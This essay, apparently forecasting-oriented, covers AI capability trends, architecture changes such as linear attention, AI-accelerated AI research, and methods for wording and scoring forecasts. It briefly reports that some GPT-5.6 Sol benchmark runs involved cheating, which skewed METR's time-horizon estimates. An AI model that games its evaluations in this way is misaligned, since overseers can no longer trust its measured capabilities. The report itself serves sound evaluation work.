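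OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses records of the company's own research, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, the task length at which agents succeed 46% of the time grew from about one hour to nearly three. That is a doubling every four and a half months, close to METR's pace. However, the kinds of tasks that researchers gave to agents may have changed over this period.

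In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is much less impressed by the same company's data because he requires 80% reliability. He calculates that agents reach it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from benchmarks predicts tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap is a matter of definition, because METR's times are for a capable outsider who is new to the project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would still leave a factor of three or four. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecast. Both calculations can be right if agents sometimes succeed at long jobs but fail fairly often at short ones.

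### How extrapolation goes wrong

**Time horizons are harder to measure for more capable models.** METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do. By the spring of 2026, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky runs could change the estimate greatly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, wrote that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration with Claude Opus 4.6 was real or a statistical artefact. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR endorsed none of its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon: 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

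**The choice of tasks affects the measured growth rate as well as the measured level.** When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with no change in the models. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program scores every task, that no task involves other people or agents, and that the people who set the human times were a small and unrepresentative group. OpenAI's internal records show growth at a similar rate, so his conclusion that the benchmark is almost uninformative goes too far. His objections are a much stronger case against treating "40 hours" on the benchmark as equivalent to a week of somebody's job.

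**Money, chips, power and text are finite.** A budget of $100 billion that grows 2.5 times a year would reach $625 billion after two years, which is at least imaginable, and almost $10 trillion after five, close to a third of the output of the US economy. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. Genewein and colleagues think training on self-generated experience may make up for a shortage of good text, but also consider it possible that the current paradigm will reach its limits by the end of the decade. Infobae reports that METR examined Anthropic's data and saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

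A slowdown in one factor could also slow another. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains in efficiency depend on scale, a company that stops buying more chips will also improve its algorithms more slowly. Genewein and colleagues treat the factors as independent when they multiply them.

A ceiling would be hard to detect early from the data, because growth towards a limit looks exponential at first. METR points out that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the limit. Suppose the time horizon follows such a curve and has reached a tenth of its maximum. Its growth rate is then only 10% lower than at the start, so a doubling time of 129 days has lengthened to 143, which is well within METR's error bars.

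**A capability trend can stay smooth while the method behind it changes.** By the figures Lee gives, GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2023. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days. At that rate, four minutes would become 37 by December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. The actual figure for o1 was 40 minutes. So somebody who knew the right rate in 2023 could have predicted o1's ability almost exactly without knowing that it would come from long written reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

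The same can happen with a larger change. If latent reasoning replaces text-based reasoning in 2028, the new models may well fall on the trend line that text-based models would have followed. It is therefore risky to infer from continued growth that the form will stay the same, or from an upward bend that it has changed.

### Steady gains and the demand for a new design

Trend lines give indirect evidence about form because they affect how much reason companies have to replace the existing design. When that design is improving quickly, a company that spends months replacing it falls behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a new core that needs half as much compute is roughly equivalent to log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 years of ordinary progress, or less than four months. If the switch delays the next model by longer than that, the company loses more progress than it gains.

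| Saving in compute from the new core | Growth of 10 times a year | 4.5 times a year (spending stays flat) | 1.5 times a year (only chips improve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16-fold (Moonshot's estimate for its hybrid) | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| 2-fold | 4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 77-fold (the transformer at 2017 compute) | 23 months | 35 months | Over 10 years |

Only a very large improvement justifies much disruption in the fastest case, while in the slowest a company could justify spending a year and a half on a core that only halves its costs. This supports the reply that a plateau would set off a search for new designs. Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts when progress plateaus. The table considers only efficiency, however, and a design that could learn on the job might be worth a long delay at any rate of growth.

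A plateau would give researchers the strongest incentive to look for new designs, but it would also make them harder to test. Some designs show their advantage only at large scale, and if companies run short of compute or investors lose patience, fewer people will be able to pay for experiments that large.

Past changes in core architecture also came before any plateau. Google had moved its translation service to recurrent networks only months before its researchers published the transformer. Alibaba and Moonshot adopted linear attention while scores on every index were climbing, because agents and long reasoning had made full attention computationally demanding. Specific bottlenecks mattered more than the general trend in both cases, with sequential training the problem in 2017 and long inputs the problem in 2025 and 2026. A shortage of fresh text would favour a different architecture, perhaps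 diffusion models, which learn far more from repeated data.

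## Whether AI will speed up the search for new designs

Estimates based on past changes in the form of AI systems assume that people will keep finding and testing new designs at about the same pace. That may be wrong, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. How much this affects their form depends on which parts of the research have become faster.

### From an idea to a frontier model

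To develop a new core, researchers propose designs, write the code for them, train small versions, select the designs that do best, and test those at larger sizes, up to the size of a product.

AI has sped up coding the most. In July 2026 METR discussed Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Proposing ideas also takes little effort now, because a model can read a hundred papers and suggest a variation within minutes.

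Chips still limit how fast the training steps can go. Even a small trial of a new attention layer takes hours, and the larger Olmo 3 model took eight weeks to train. AI can shorten a training run only by making the code or the method more efficient. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves the code. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the model starts the next round from the best versions. AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation in the training of Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by about 1%. That is a real saving at Google's scale, but the speedup did not change Gemini's design.

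### What automated searches have found

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searched for new linear attention designs at small scale without human involvement. It proposed designs, wrote the code, trained the models, analysed the results and used them to choose the next experiment. It ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 11 GPU hours each. Xu and colleagues first counted 106 state-of-the-art designs among the results and later revised the count to 105. The best one improved on DeltaNet, the starting design, nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 does.

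Most of the search used tiny networks with about 20 million weights, and promising designs got a second test at about 340 million, less than a quarter of GPT-2's size. None of the best-known hybrids, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, uses a design from this search.

The count of 105 is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Even if none of the 1,773 designs were really better than the best earlier one, about 106 would appear to beat it if each had a 6% chance of doing so through random variation. Retesting at a larger size removes many such flukes, so the few designs that did well in the most demanding tests are better evidence than the total.

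*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar system that starts with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers. Its software checks that no information leaks from later tokens to earlier ones, since a model that could see the next word would get an excellent score by copying it. Only five designs went on to larger tests. The system also searched for better training data and training algorithms, which suggests that its method isn't specific to architecture.

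By October 2026, the agents doing the searching were much stronger. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) used 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of 80 rounds of research. Up to eight worked in parallel, but they proposed ideas one at a time to avoid duplicates. Once each had taken a turn, a formula chose which agent went next, balancing its past success against how rarely it had been tried. Designs that needed more computation were trained on fewer tokens, so none could win just by using more computation.

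The search used models of about 150 million weights, and the best design was then tested at 1.3 billion. That is still smaller than GPT-2, although a frontier model was doing the research. In all three projects, people had also decided in advance that the new design would use some kind of linear attention. None of the agents was asked to find something as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks.

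The public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible allows a better comparison with people. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps, making about 10,000 runs and using 14,000 GPU hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 started from 3,290 and got down to 2,726 in under nine days, 82% of the way to the human record.

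Agents in the two-week experiment could change only the optimiser, the starting weights and various training settings, so they couldn't have found a new core. Agents with more freedom haven't necessarily used it. According to backlist, a site that collects technical links, three coding agents in a test called NanoGPT-Bench mostly tuned settings and recovered 9.3% of human progress. By contrast, the Muon optimiser, which people introduced to the contest in October 2024, cut training time by 21% on its own.

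Published successes probably make agents look better than they are. METR warns that reports of AI contributions favour successes, and that it is hard to tell how much human effort each contribution would have taken. People often fail too. The Decoder reports that two of the contest's most active participants told METR they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A one-percent speed-up took people about 16 hours of work. Agents whose failures take up little human time could therefore be useful even if their ideas are worse on average, provided there is enough compute to test them.

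### How much faster research has become

The evidence from inside the leading companies is about capability rather than new designs, but it shows how much AI already helps. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and that METR guesses about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

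Outsiders can't check that last guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

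Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that part of the speed-up comes from extra chips for experiments, which a company has a strong reason to give its researchers when they work faster. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once those chips are counted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't answer an objection about compute for experiments.

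OpenAI has published a different measure, its models' average penalty when predicting the next token in a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A model that scored 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

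OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. This is the most direct evidence that AI has already affected the form of frontier models, but OpenAI doesn't describe the contributions, and they could be as small as a better training setting.

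### Competing forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI will soon take over the research that produces the next generation of AI, in a video essay of 13 November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The first forecast in the table comes from that essay, as quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The second comes from the quotation in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his forecast in *Import AI 455* (2026).

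| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
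| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

None of these forecasts is about form. Kokotajlo's comes closest, because he expects automated research to quickly remove limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data, and to produce AI that learns flexibly from many kinds of experience. That would probably require a large change in the learning regime. Patel's forecast could come true through improvements to transformers alone.

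Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over whether AI can keep accelerating research on a fixed stock of chips. That depends largely on whether more ideas help without more compute to test them. In the scenario he doubts, each better AI uses the same chips more efficiently to find a still better one, until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

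### Ten times faster design with the same tests

Suppose, using invented times, that a new core needs 10 weeks of design and programming, 4 weeks of small training runs, and 12 weeks of tests at scale. AI then makes the design work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the tests.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a design and write the code | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Train small versions and select | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
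| Test at scale | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total | 26 weeks | 17 weeks |

The whole process becomes only 1.5 times faster. Even if design took no time, the total would still be 16 weeks, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.6 times.

Economists' models of research are more optimistic. Tadepalli uses one in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Ten times more labour with the same compute then gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times as much progress, and the formula has no ceiling. It assumes that extra thought can always replace some computation. Researchers do have ways to make that exchange: they can catch a mistake before it wastes a run, stop a hopeless run early, or design an experiment that answers two questions at once. The table allows none of this. But the formula can't be right at the extreme either, since a billion researchers with one chip couldn't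 test a frontier model.

The experience at Anthropic suggests that compute already matters a lot. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who use the company's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as without AI. Overall progress has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both figures could be right:

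1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling its growth through methods alone requires finding improvements roughly two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, finding improvements that fast takes the square of that factor in labour, or about four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

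Self-reports of productivity are unreliable, so the agreement between 10 and 12 may be partly luck. If Cotra is right, though, most of the gain in researchers' speed doesn't carry over to the final model. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated a similar loss from a smaller gain, with engineers working 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

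Generating more ideas can also improve the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. But a team with a fixed supply of compute that tests ten times as many ideas can give each test only a tenth of the compute, unless it can discard the bad ideas in advance. Good judgement about ideas is therefore valuable, and Epoch AI's hand-graded test suggests that current models may lack it.

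Smaller tests may also miss the designs that matter most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A search at the lower scale would probably miss it.

Davidson still thinks this is only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Scale does make past research look more productive than it would have been on fixed compute, but he guesses companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to distort the figures much.

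### New designs or quicker refinement

By the same arithmetic, a refinement that takes 10 weeks to design and one week to test goes from 11 weeks to 2, a speed-up of 5.5, compared with 1.5 for the new core. AI therefore speeds up work most when it is quick to test, such as tuning the optimiser, filtering data and writing faster code. Agents have had most of their successes in these areas.

Refinement has also brought large gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes, which include the optimiser and settings as well as the architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 330,000 times fewer than DeepSeek V3, so the results may understate the value of designs that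 need scale. Even so, a company with thousands of agents has good reason to assign many of them to improving data.

Automated research also needs a score that it can try to improve. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that AI research has good ones, above all the error on unseen text. He is replying to Cindy Wu, who objects that choosing a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel has the better case for a new core, because researchers can compare two designs by their error at equal compute. Wu's objection is stronger for the learning regime and the reasoning medium. OpenAI notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its error on unseen text. A search guided only by that error would therefore have missed written reasoning, the biggest change of form outside the core since 2017.

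Other effects of automation favour new designs. MiniMax gave up linear attention partly because the software for it was immature, and coding agents can now write much of that software. This weakens one of the transformer's main advantages, the years of engineering behind it. Pachocki also thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He reasons that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. He acknowledges that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a proof without the training runs needed to test a new core.

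If the search for a new core sped up 1.5-fold, as in the example, the 13% base rate for a replacement within two years would rise to about 19%. With the 3.5-fold speed-up from the formula, it would rise to about 40%. The lower figure is more plausible for now, because the automated searches have covered only linear attention designs in models smaller than GPT-2, and companies would still have to find the compute for the last test, which needs the most.

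## How to judge a claim that AI will be transformed within one or two years

Faster research raises a base rate, but anyone judging a new claim about AI first has to work out which base rate applies. That depends on the claim's wording, so the procedure below starts with the wording and ends with a probability that someone can check later.

1. Say which part of form, or which capability, the claim concerns.
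2. Write resolution criteria.
3. Start from a base rate for that kind of change.
4. Check the pipeline for a result at the right scale.
5. Adjust for faster research and for the pull of existing chips, software and investment.
6. Compare the estimate with markets and informed opponents.
7. Record a probability, and score it when the date comes.

Two claims with a deadline of 31 December 2028 show how this works. The first is that the highest-scoring public model will use no full attention layers, and the second is that a leading public model will make lasting updates to its own weights from use. The probabilities and multipliers in both estimates are illustrative. Careful people would choose different ones, so it matters which choices change the answer most.

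### From a slogan to a question

The claim "AI will be transformed by 2028" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because a higher test score, a better robot or a new attention layer could each count as a transformation. One open forecast in the State of AI Report consists only of the words "AGI 2027." Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and compute while setting its own agenda. The second forecast is easier to judge because it specifies what would be compared and under what conditions, though people could still dispute the result.

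The first worked claim concerns the core and the second the learning regime. Either could come true without making AI much more useful.

The next step is to make the claim's terms stricter, and the replies to Testingthewaters' failed 2025 prediction on LessWrong are a good example. The prediction set a size limit of a tenth of GPT-4's weights, which ordinary transformers could nearly meet, so one reader suggested asking for a model a hundred times smaller, or limiting training compute or data instead. The same reader thought the phrase about being inspired by a certain line of research was too loose. A firmer version would require that less than 10% of the compute used before release go to training on a fixed, shuffled dataset.

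These suggestions are all ways to word the claim so that believers and doubters would predict different results. A simple test is whether the claim would come true if transformers just kept improving as usual.

The claim about attention does badly on this question because Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, already meets the description, as Raschka explains. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists ten models with at least 500 billion weights from October and November 2026. Five of them, including all three with a trillion weights or more, have no full attention layers, so this design is already common. Removing attention altogether would mean replacing the core, but every 2026 model in the gallery keeps some form of it.

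### Writing the criteria

| | No full attention layers | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|
| Models that count | Any that the public can use or download | The same |
| Rank | Top of the Epoch Capabilities Index on the date | Within 8 points of the top |
| What must be true | At the longest input, no layer lets a token draw separately on every earlier token | Customers' use changes the weights, and the effect lasts at least 30 days |
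| Borderline cases | Sparse attention with a fixed limit qualifies | Notes, retrieval and versions that staff approve one by one don't qualify |
| Undisclosed designs | Three outside engineers vote on what is more likely | Count as "no" |
| Who decides | A named person with no stake in the answer | The same |

The word "separately" settles the status of DeepSeek V4. It qualifies, because its layers merge older tokens into groups.

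The index also has to be fixed in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months where the test data was private, but only 4 to 6 months where it was public. Someone who picked the benchmark afterwards would have a fair amount of control over which model counts as the leader. An average can also hide one score that differs dramatically from the rest, according to Interconnects. The threshold of 8 points for a "leading" model is the average gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

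The hardest problem is that the top model usually comes from a company that keeps its design secret. When public information doesn't settle whether a model is a transformer, Manifold's question about the first AGI counts it as one if its developer describes it that way. This allows the question to be resolved, but the answer then depends on how the company markets its model. The question also excludes state-space layers but not linear attention, although both keep a running summary of fixed size.

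*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* contains a suitable test for learning from use. After training on a fact, the model answers a question about it without the fact in the input, so a right answer must come from the weights. An outsider testing a commercial product can't be sure that it isn't looking up notes, so whoever judges the claim would also need a technical description from the company.

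Two recent papers are borderline cases. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four runs by itself and passed three with an external store. This learning is useful, but it doesn't count here because the weights don't change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) changes the weights, using logged conversations that each contain a task, the model's answer and the user's next message. One message may justify several changes that apply in different situations, or no lasting change at all, so the method tries to learn only what the feedback supports. The claim would come true if a company ran such updates automatically every night, but not if its staff collected the logs for three months and then released a new version.

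### Choosing the starting point

Since 2012 the learning regime has changed twice, first with human feedback and then with trained reasoning. By the simple formula, two changes in 14 years give a 25% chance of another within two years. That figure covers any such change, but the claim is about a particular one, learning from use. Because this is the most widely discussed candidate, it deserves a large share of the 25%. A reasonable starting range is 12% to 25%, with 18% in the middle.

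For the claim about attention, the share of large models that already qualify is a better starting point than the 13% base rate for replacing the core, because the claim doesn't require a replacement. That share was three out of eight in the first four months of 2026, counting DeepSeek V4, and five out of ten in October and November. If the closed companies choose as the open ones do, the chance is about 50%. Ten models are a small sample, and companies with more chips may choose differently, so the range is 30% to 70%.

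### The pipeline argument

A new design takes time to get from a convincing result to a frontier model. A claim that AI will be transformed by the end of 2028 therefore implies that such a result will exist earlier, and past lead times suggest how much earlier.

| Precedent | Lead time | Latest date for a convincing result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning, added to existing models | 6–7 months | June 2028 |
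| Kimi Linear to Kimi K3, at one company | 9 months | March 2028 |
| Median of past changes | 2 years | December 2026 |
| Mixture of experts | 8 years | December 2020 |

Most of these lead times run until a design became standard, so the dates are slightly too strict for a claim about a single model, which could come true sooner. The result must also come from a large enough model. Moonshot scaled its design up about 60-fold in one step, but going from 1 billion weights to a trillion would be a thousandfold increase. Without a precedent for a jump that large, a forecaster should expect at least one intermediate model.

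Success on one benchmark isn't enough to make a result convincing. Testingthewaters relied on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's puzzle scores, but one reader compared that small network to AlphaZero, a board-game program with perhaps 23 million weights, whose skill at Go didn't show that it could learn language. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that MiniMax's linear attention seemed to work on ordinary prompts but did poorly in conversations with several turns.

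The comparison also has to be fair. A large advantage over an untuned baseline is weak evidence until someone tests a standard design in the same setup, as ARC Prize did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

The claim about attention passes easily because models with trillions of weights already qualify. But the starting figure of 50% was based on those same models, so raising it again would count the evidence twice.

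There is much less evidence for learning from use. One test taught models only twenty facts, and Google's Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights. *In-Cell Learning* divides its argument that a released model can keep learning into eight steps and leaves the last one open. Only the faster routes in the table leave much time within one or two years. This should lower the probability, but not to zero, because a company may have unpublished results, as OpenAI seems to have had before o1.

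Odds make such adjustments easier. If p is the probability, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 18% becomes 0.22. If missing evidence halves the odds to 0.11, the probability falls to 0.11/1.11, or about 10%.

### Faster research and the pull of existing systems

AI speeds up work on refinements more than work on new cores. Sparse attention is a refinement, and half of the large open-weight models already have it, so AI's help raises the odds of the first claim only modestly, perhaps by a factor of 1 to 1.5. Learning from use still needs a discovery, so faster research could raise its odds more, by a factor of 1.2 to 3. That range allows for disagreement over how much chips limit research.

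Existing software holds back new kinds of attention less than it used to. The open-source software vLLM could run K3 on the day the model's weights came out, after its developers worked with Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD (vLLM, 2026). But the first claim is about the highest-scoring model. The main benefit of removing full attention is lower cost, and a rich company could keep a few full-attention layers if they added even one point to its model's score.

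Companies and their customers have reasons to prefer models with frozen weights to models that learn from use. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today", says Gabe Goodhart of IBM in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. A model that learned continuously might also behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to secure.

But laboratories have a strong commercial incentive to build models that learn on the job. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users, and none of it improves the model. He also argues that current training works best on tasks that a thousand copies of a model can attempt in identical conditions. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times, so models would have to learn the skills these require from scarce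 real experience.

| | No full attention layers | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% (30–70%) | 18% (12–25%) |
| Pipeline | × 1, already counted | × 0.5 (0.3–0.8) |
| Faster research | × 1.2 (1–1.5) | × 1.5 (1.2–3) |
| Pull of existing systems | × 0.8 (0.5–1.1) | × 0.7 (0.5–1) |
| Result | 49% (18–79%) | 10% (2–44%) |

The multipliers apply to the odds. The outer figures in the last row are calculated with every choice at its lowest or every choice at its highest. Either case is unlikely, so these figures exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat.

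### Which assumption matters most

Of the four assumptions in the estimate for learning from use, the one about research speed has the largest effect. Changing it alone gives results from 8% to 19%. Changing the pipeline factor gives results from 6% to 16%, and the other two assumptions matter less. Changing the criteria would matter much more. If they also counted versions that learned from customers' conversations but that staff approved one by one, 70% might be too low an estimate.

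The wording matters even more for the claim about attention:

| Version of the claim | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Only open-weight models compete | 75% |
| All models compete, and engineers vote on undisclosed designs | 49% |
| All models compete, and undisclosed designs count as "no" | 10% |
| As in the second row, but with no attention of any kind | 3% |

The first version is already true, so it only has to still be true in two years. The estimate for the third is 49% times a 20% chance that the winner's design becomes public. The estimate for the last starts from the 13% base rate for a new core and divides the odds by five, because no large model in the pipeline has dropped attention. It then applies the same middle factors for research speed and existing systems as the estimate for learning from use.

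Two people could agree about every technical fact and still give 75% and 3% to what sounds like the same prediction, because they may have different criteria for what counts as "transformed". They should compare those criteria before arguing about evidence.

### Markets and opponents

The markets described earlier don't help much here. The market on transformers losing their dominance concerns a much larger change than the loss of full attention. The one on a significant advance in architecture doesn't cover learning from use. When a trader on Manifold asked about continual learning, the question's creator replied that it was mostly independent of the criteria.

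Market prices are also least informative when an event is unlikely. When the price is 9%, a trader who is certain the event won't happen must put up 91 units for a year or two to earn 9. Many won't bother, so the price may stay too high.

The best argument against Patel's view, which he sets out himself, is that a model's weights wouldn't have to change if its input could hold six months of work, about as long as employees may need to become productive. He doubts that this would be practical for experience gathered across many users. If the argument is right, the second claim could fail even if AI learns very well on the job. That is a reason to keep the factor for existing systems below 1, where it already is.

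Claims by founders need particular care. Dario Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. He may well know of results that outsiders don't, but his company also benefits if people believe him. Large investments don't provide independent confirmation. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often those making the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts can reinforce each other. Companies may also spend because they fear a competitor will get there first. A founder's statement is a good reason to look for a test, but the test results should determine how much the estimate changes.

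In this case, neither the markets nor the opponents add enough to change the two estimates, which stay at 49% and 10%.

### Keeping score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
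|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 49% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Testingthewaters gave 75% to something that didn't happen, for a score of 0.56. The commenter who gave it 10% scored 0.01.

Exaggerating doesn't pay. For someone who believes the chance is 10% but reports r, the expected score is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r² = (r − 0.1)² + 0.09

which is lowest when r is 0.1. However, on rare events even a lazy forecaster does well. If one out of ten changes happens, someone who always answers 0% averages 0.10, and someone who always answers 10% averages 0.09. A forecaster's score therefore means little until one compares it with the score from simply repeating the base rate.

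None of this works if people change the question after the deadline. In 2020, the State of AI Report predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters, and it graded this a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated the training of models of up to 32 trillion. A reader who expected a finished, usable model would have called it a miss. Partial credit also leaves the result open to interpretation. Of the report's ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so its success rate was 20% if partial hits count as zero and 45% if they count as half. The predictions had no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

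Testingthewaters behaved better than most, admitting to lower confidence before the deadline while maintaining that this line of research could produce results in unexpected ways. That may be true, but the claim has no date, so it can't count in favor of the original dated prediction.

A claim with a firm date is easy to check. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, extended a line through the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one index until it reached zero. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

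### Are point estimates worth making?

Sarma and colleagues would be wary of a figure like 10%. They rate specific predictions about AGI as the least reliable kind of evidence they reviewed, and they note that being well calibrated on short, precise questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed. They advise using forecasts to build scenarios. Governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for a range of AI futures in the same way.

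No forecaster will build up a long enough track record on rare changes in the form of AI to show whether 2% or 10% is the better estimate, because there have been only about five major changes since 2012. Suppose the true chance of each change is 10%, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 2%. The first forecaster's squared error will be lower by an average of only 0.0064 per question. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores, so it would take about 225 independent questions before the difference was twice as large as the random variation.

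But people who decline to give a number still have to act. A company that orders chips designed for today's models is in effect betting against a quick change, and if it states a probability, others can at least question the bet. Preparing for scenarios takes money and attention, so someone has to decide which ones are likely enough to prepare for. As the two worked claims show, trying to reach a number can also reveal that people disagree about wording, which they might never discover by discussing scenarios.

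The best reply to the shortage of data is to add questions that resolve sooner. Take the milestone that by the end of 2027, a published test will show a model with at least 50 billion weights learning from real users for three months without losing its old abilities. Suppose the chance of that is 15%. If it happens, learning from use by the end of 2028 might have a 45% chance, and otherwise 4%. Together these give

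0.15 × 45% + 0.85 × 4% ≈ 10%

which is the same estimate as before, but now part of it can be checked a year earlier. If 2027 ends without such a test, the forecast should drop to 4% straight away.
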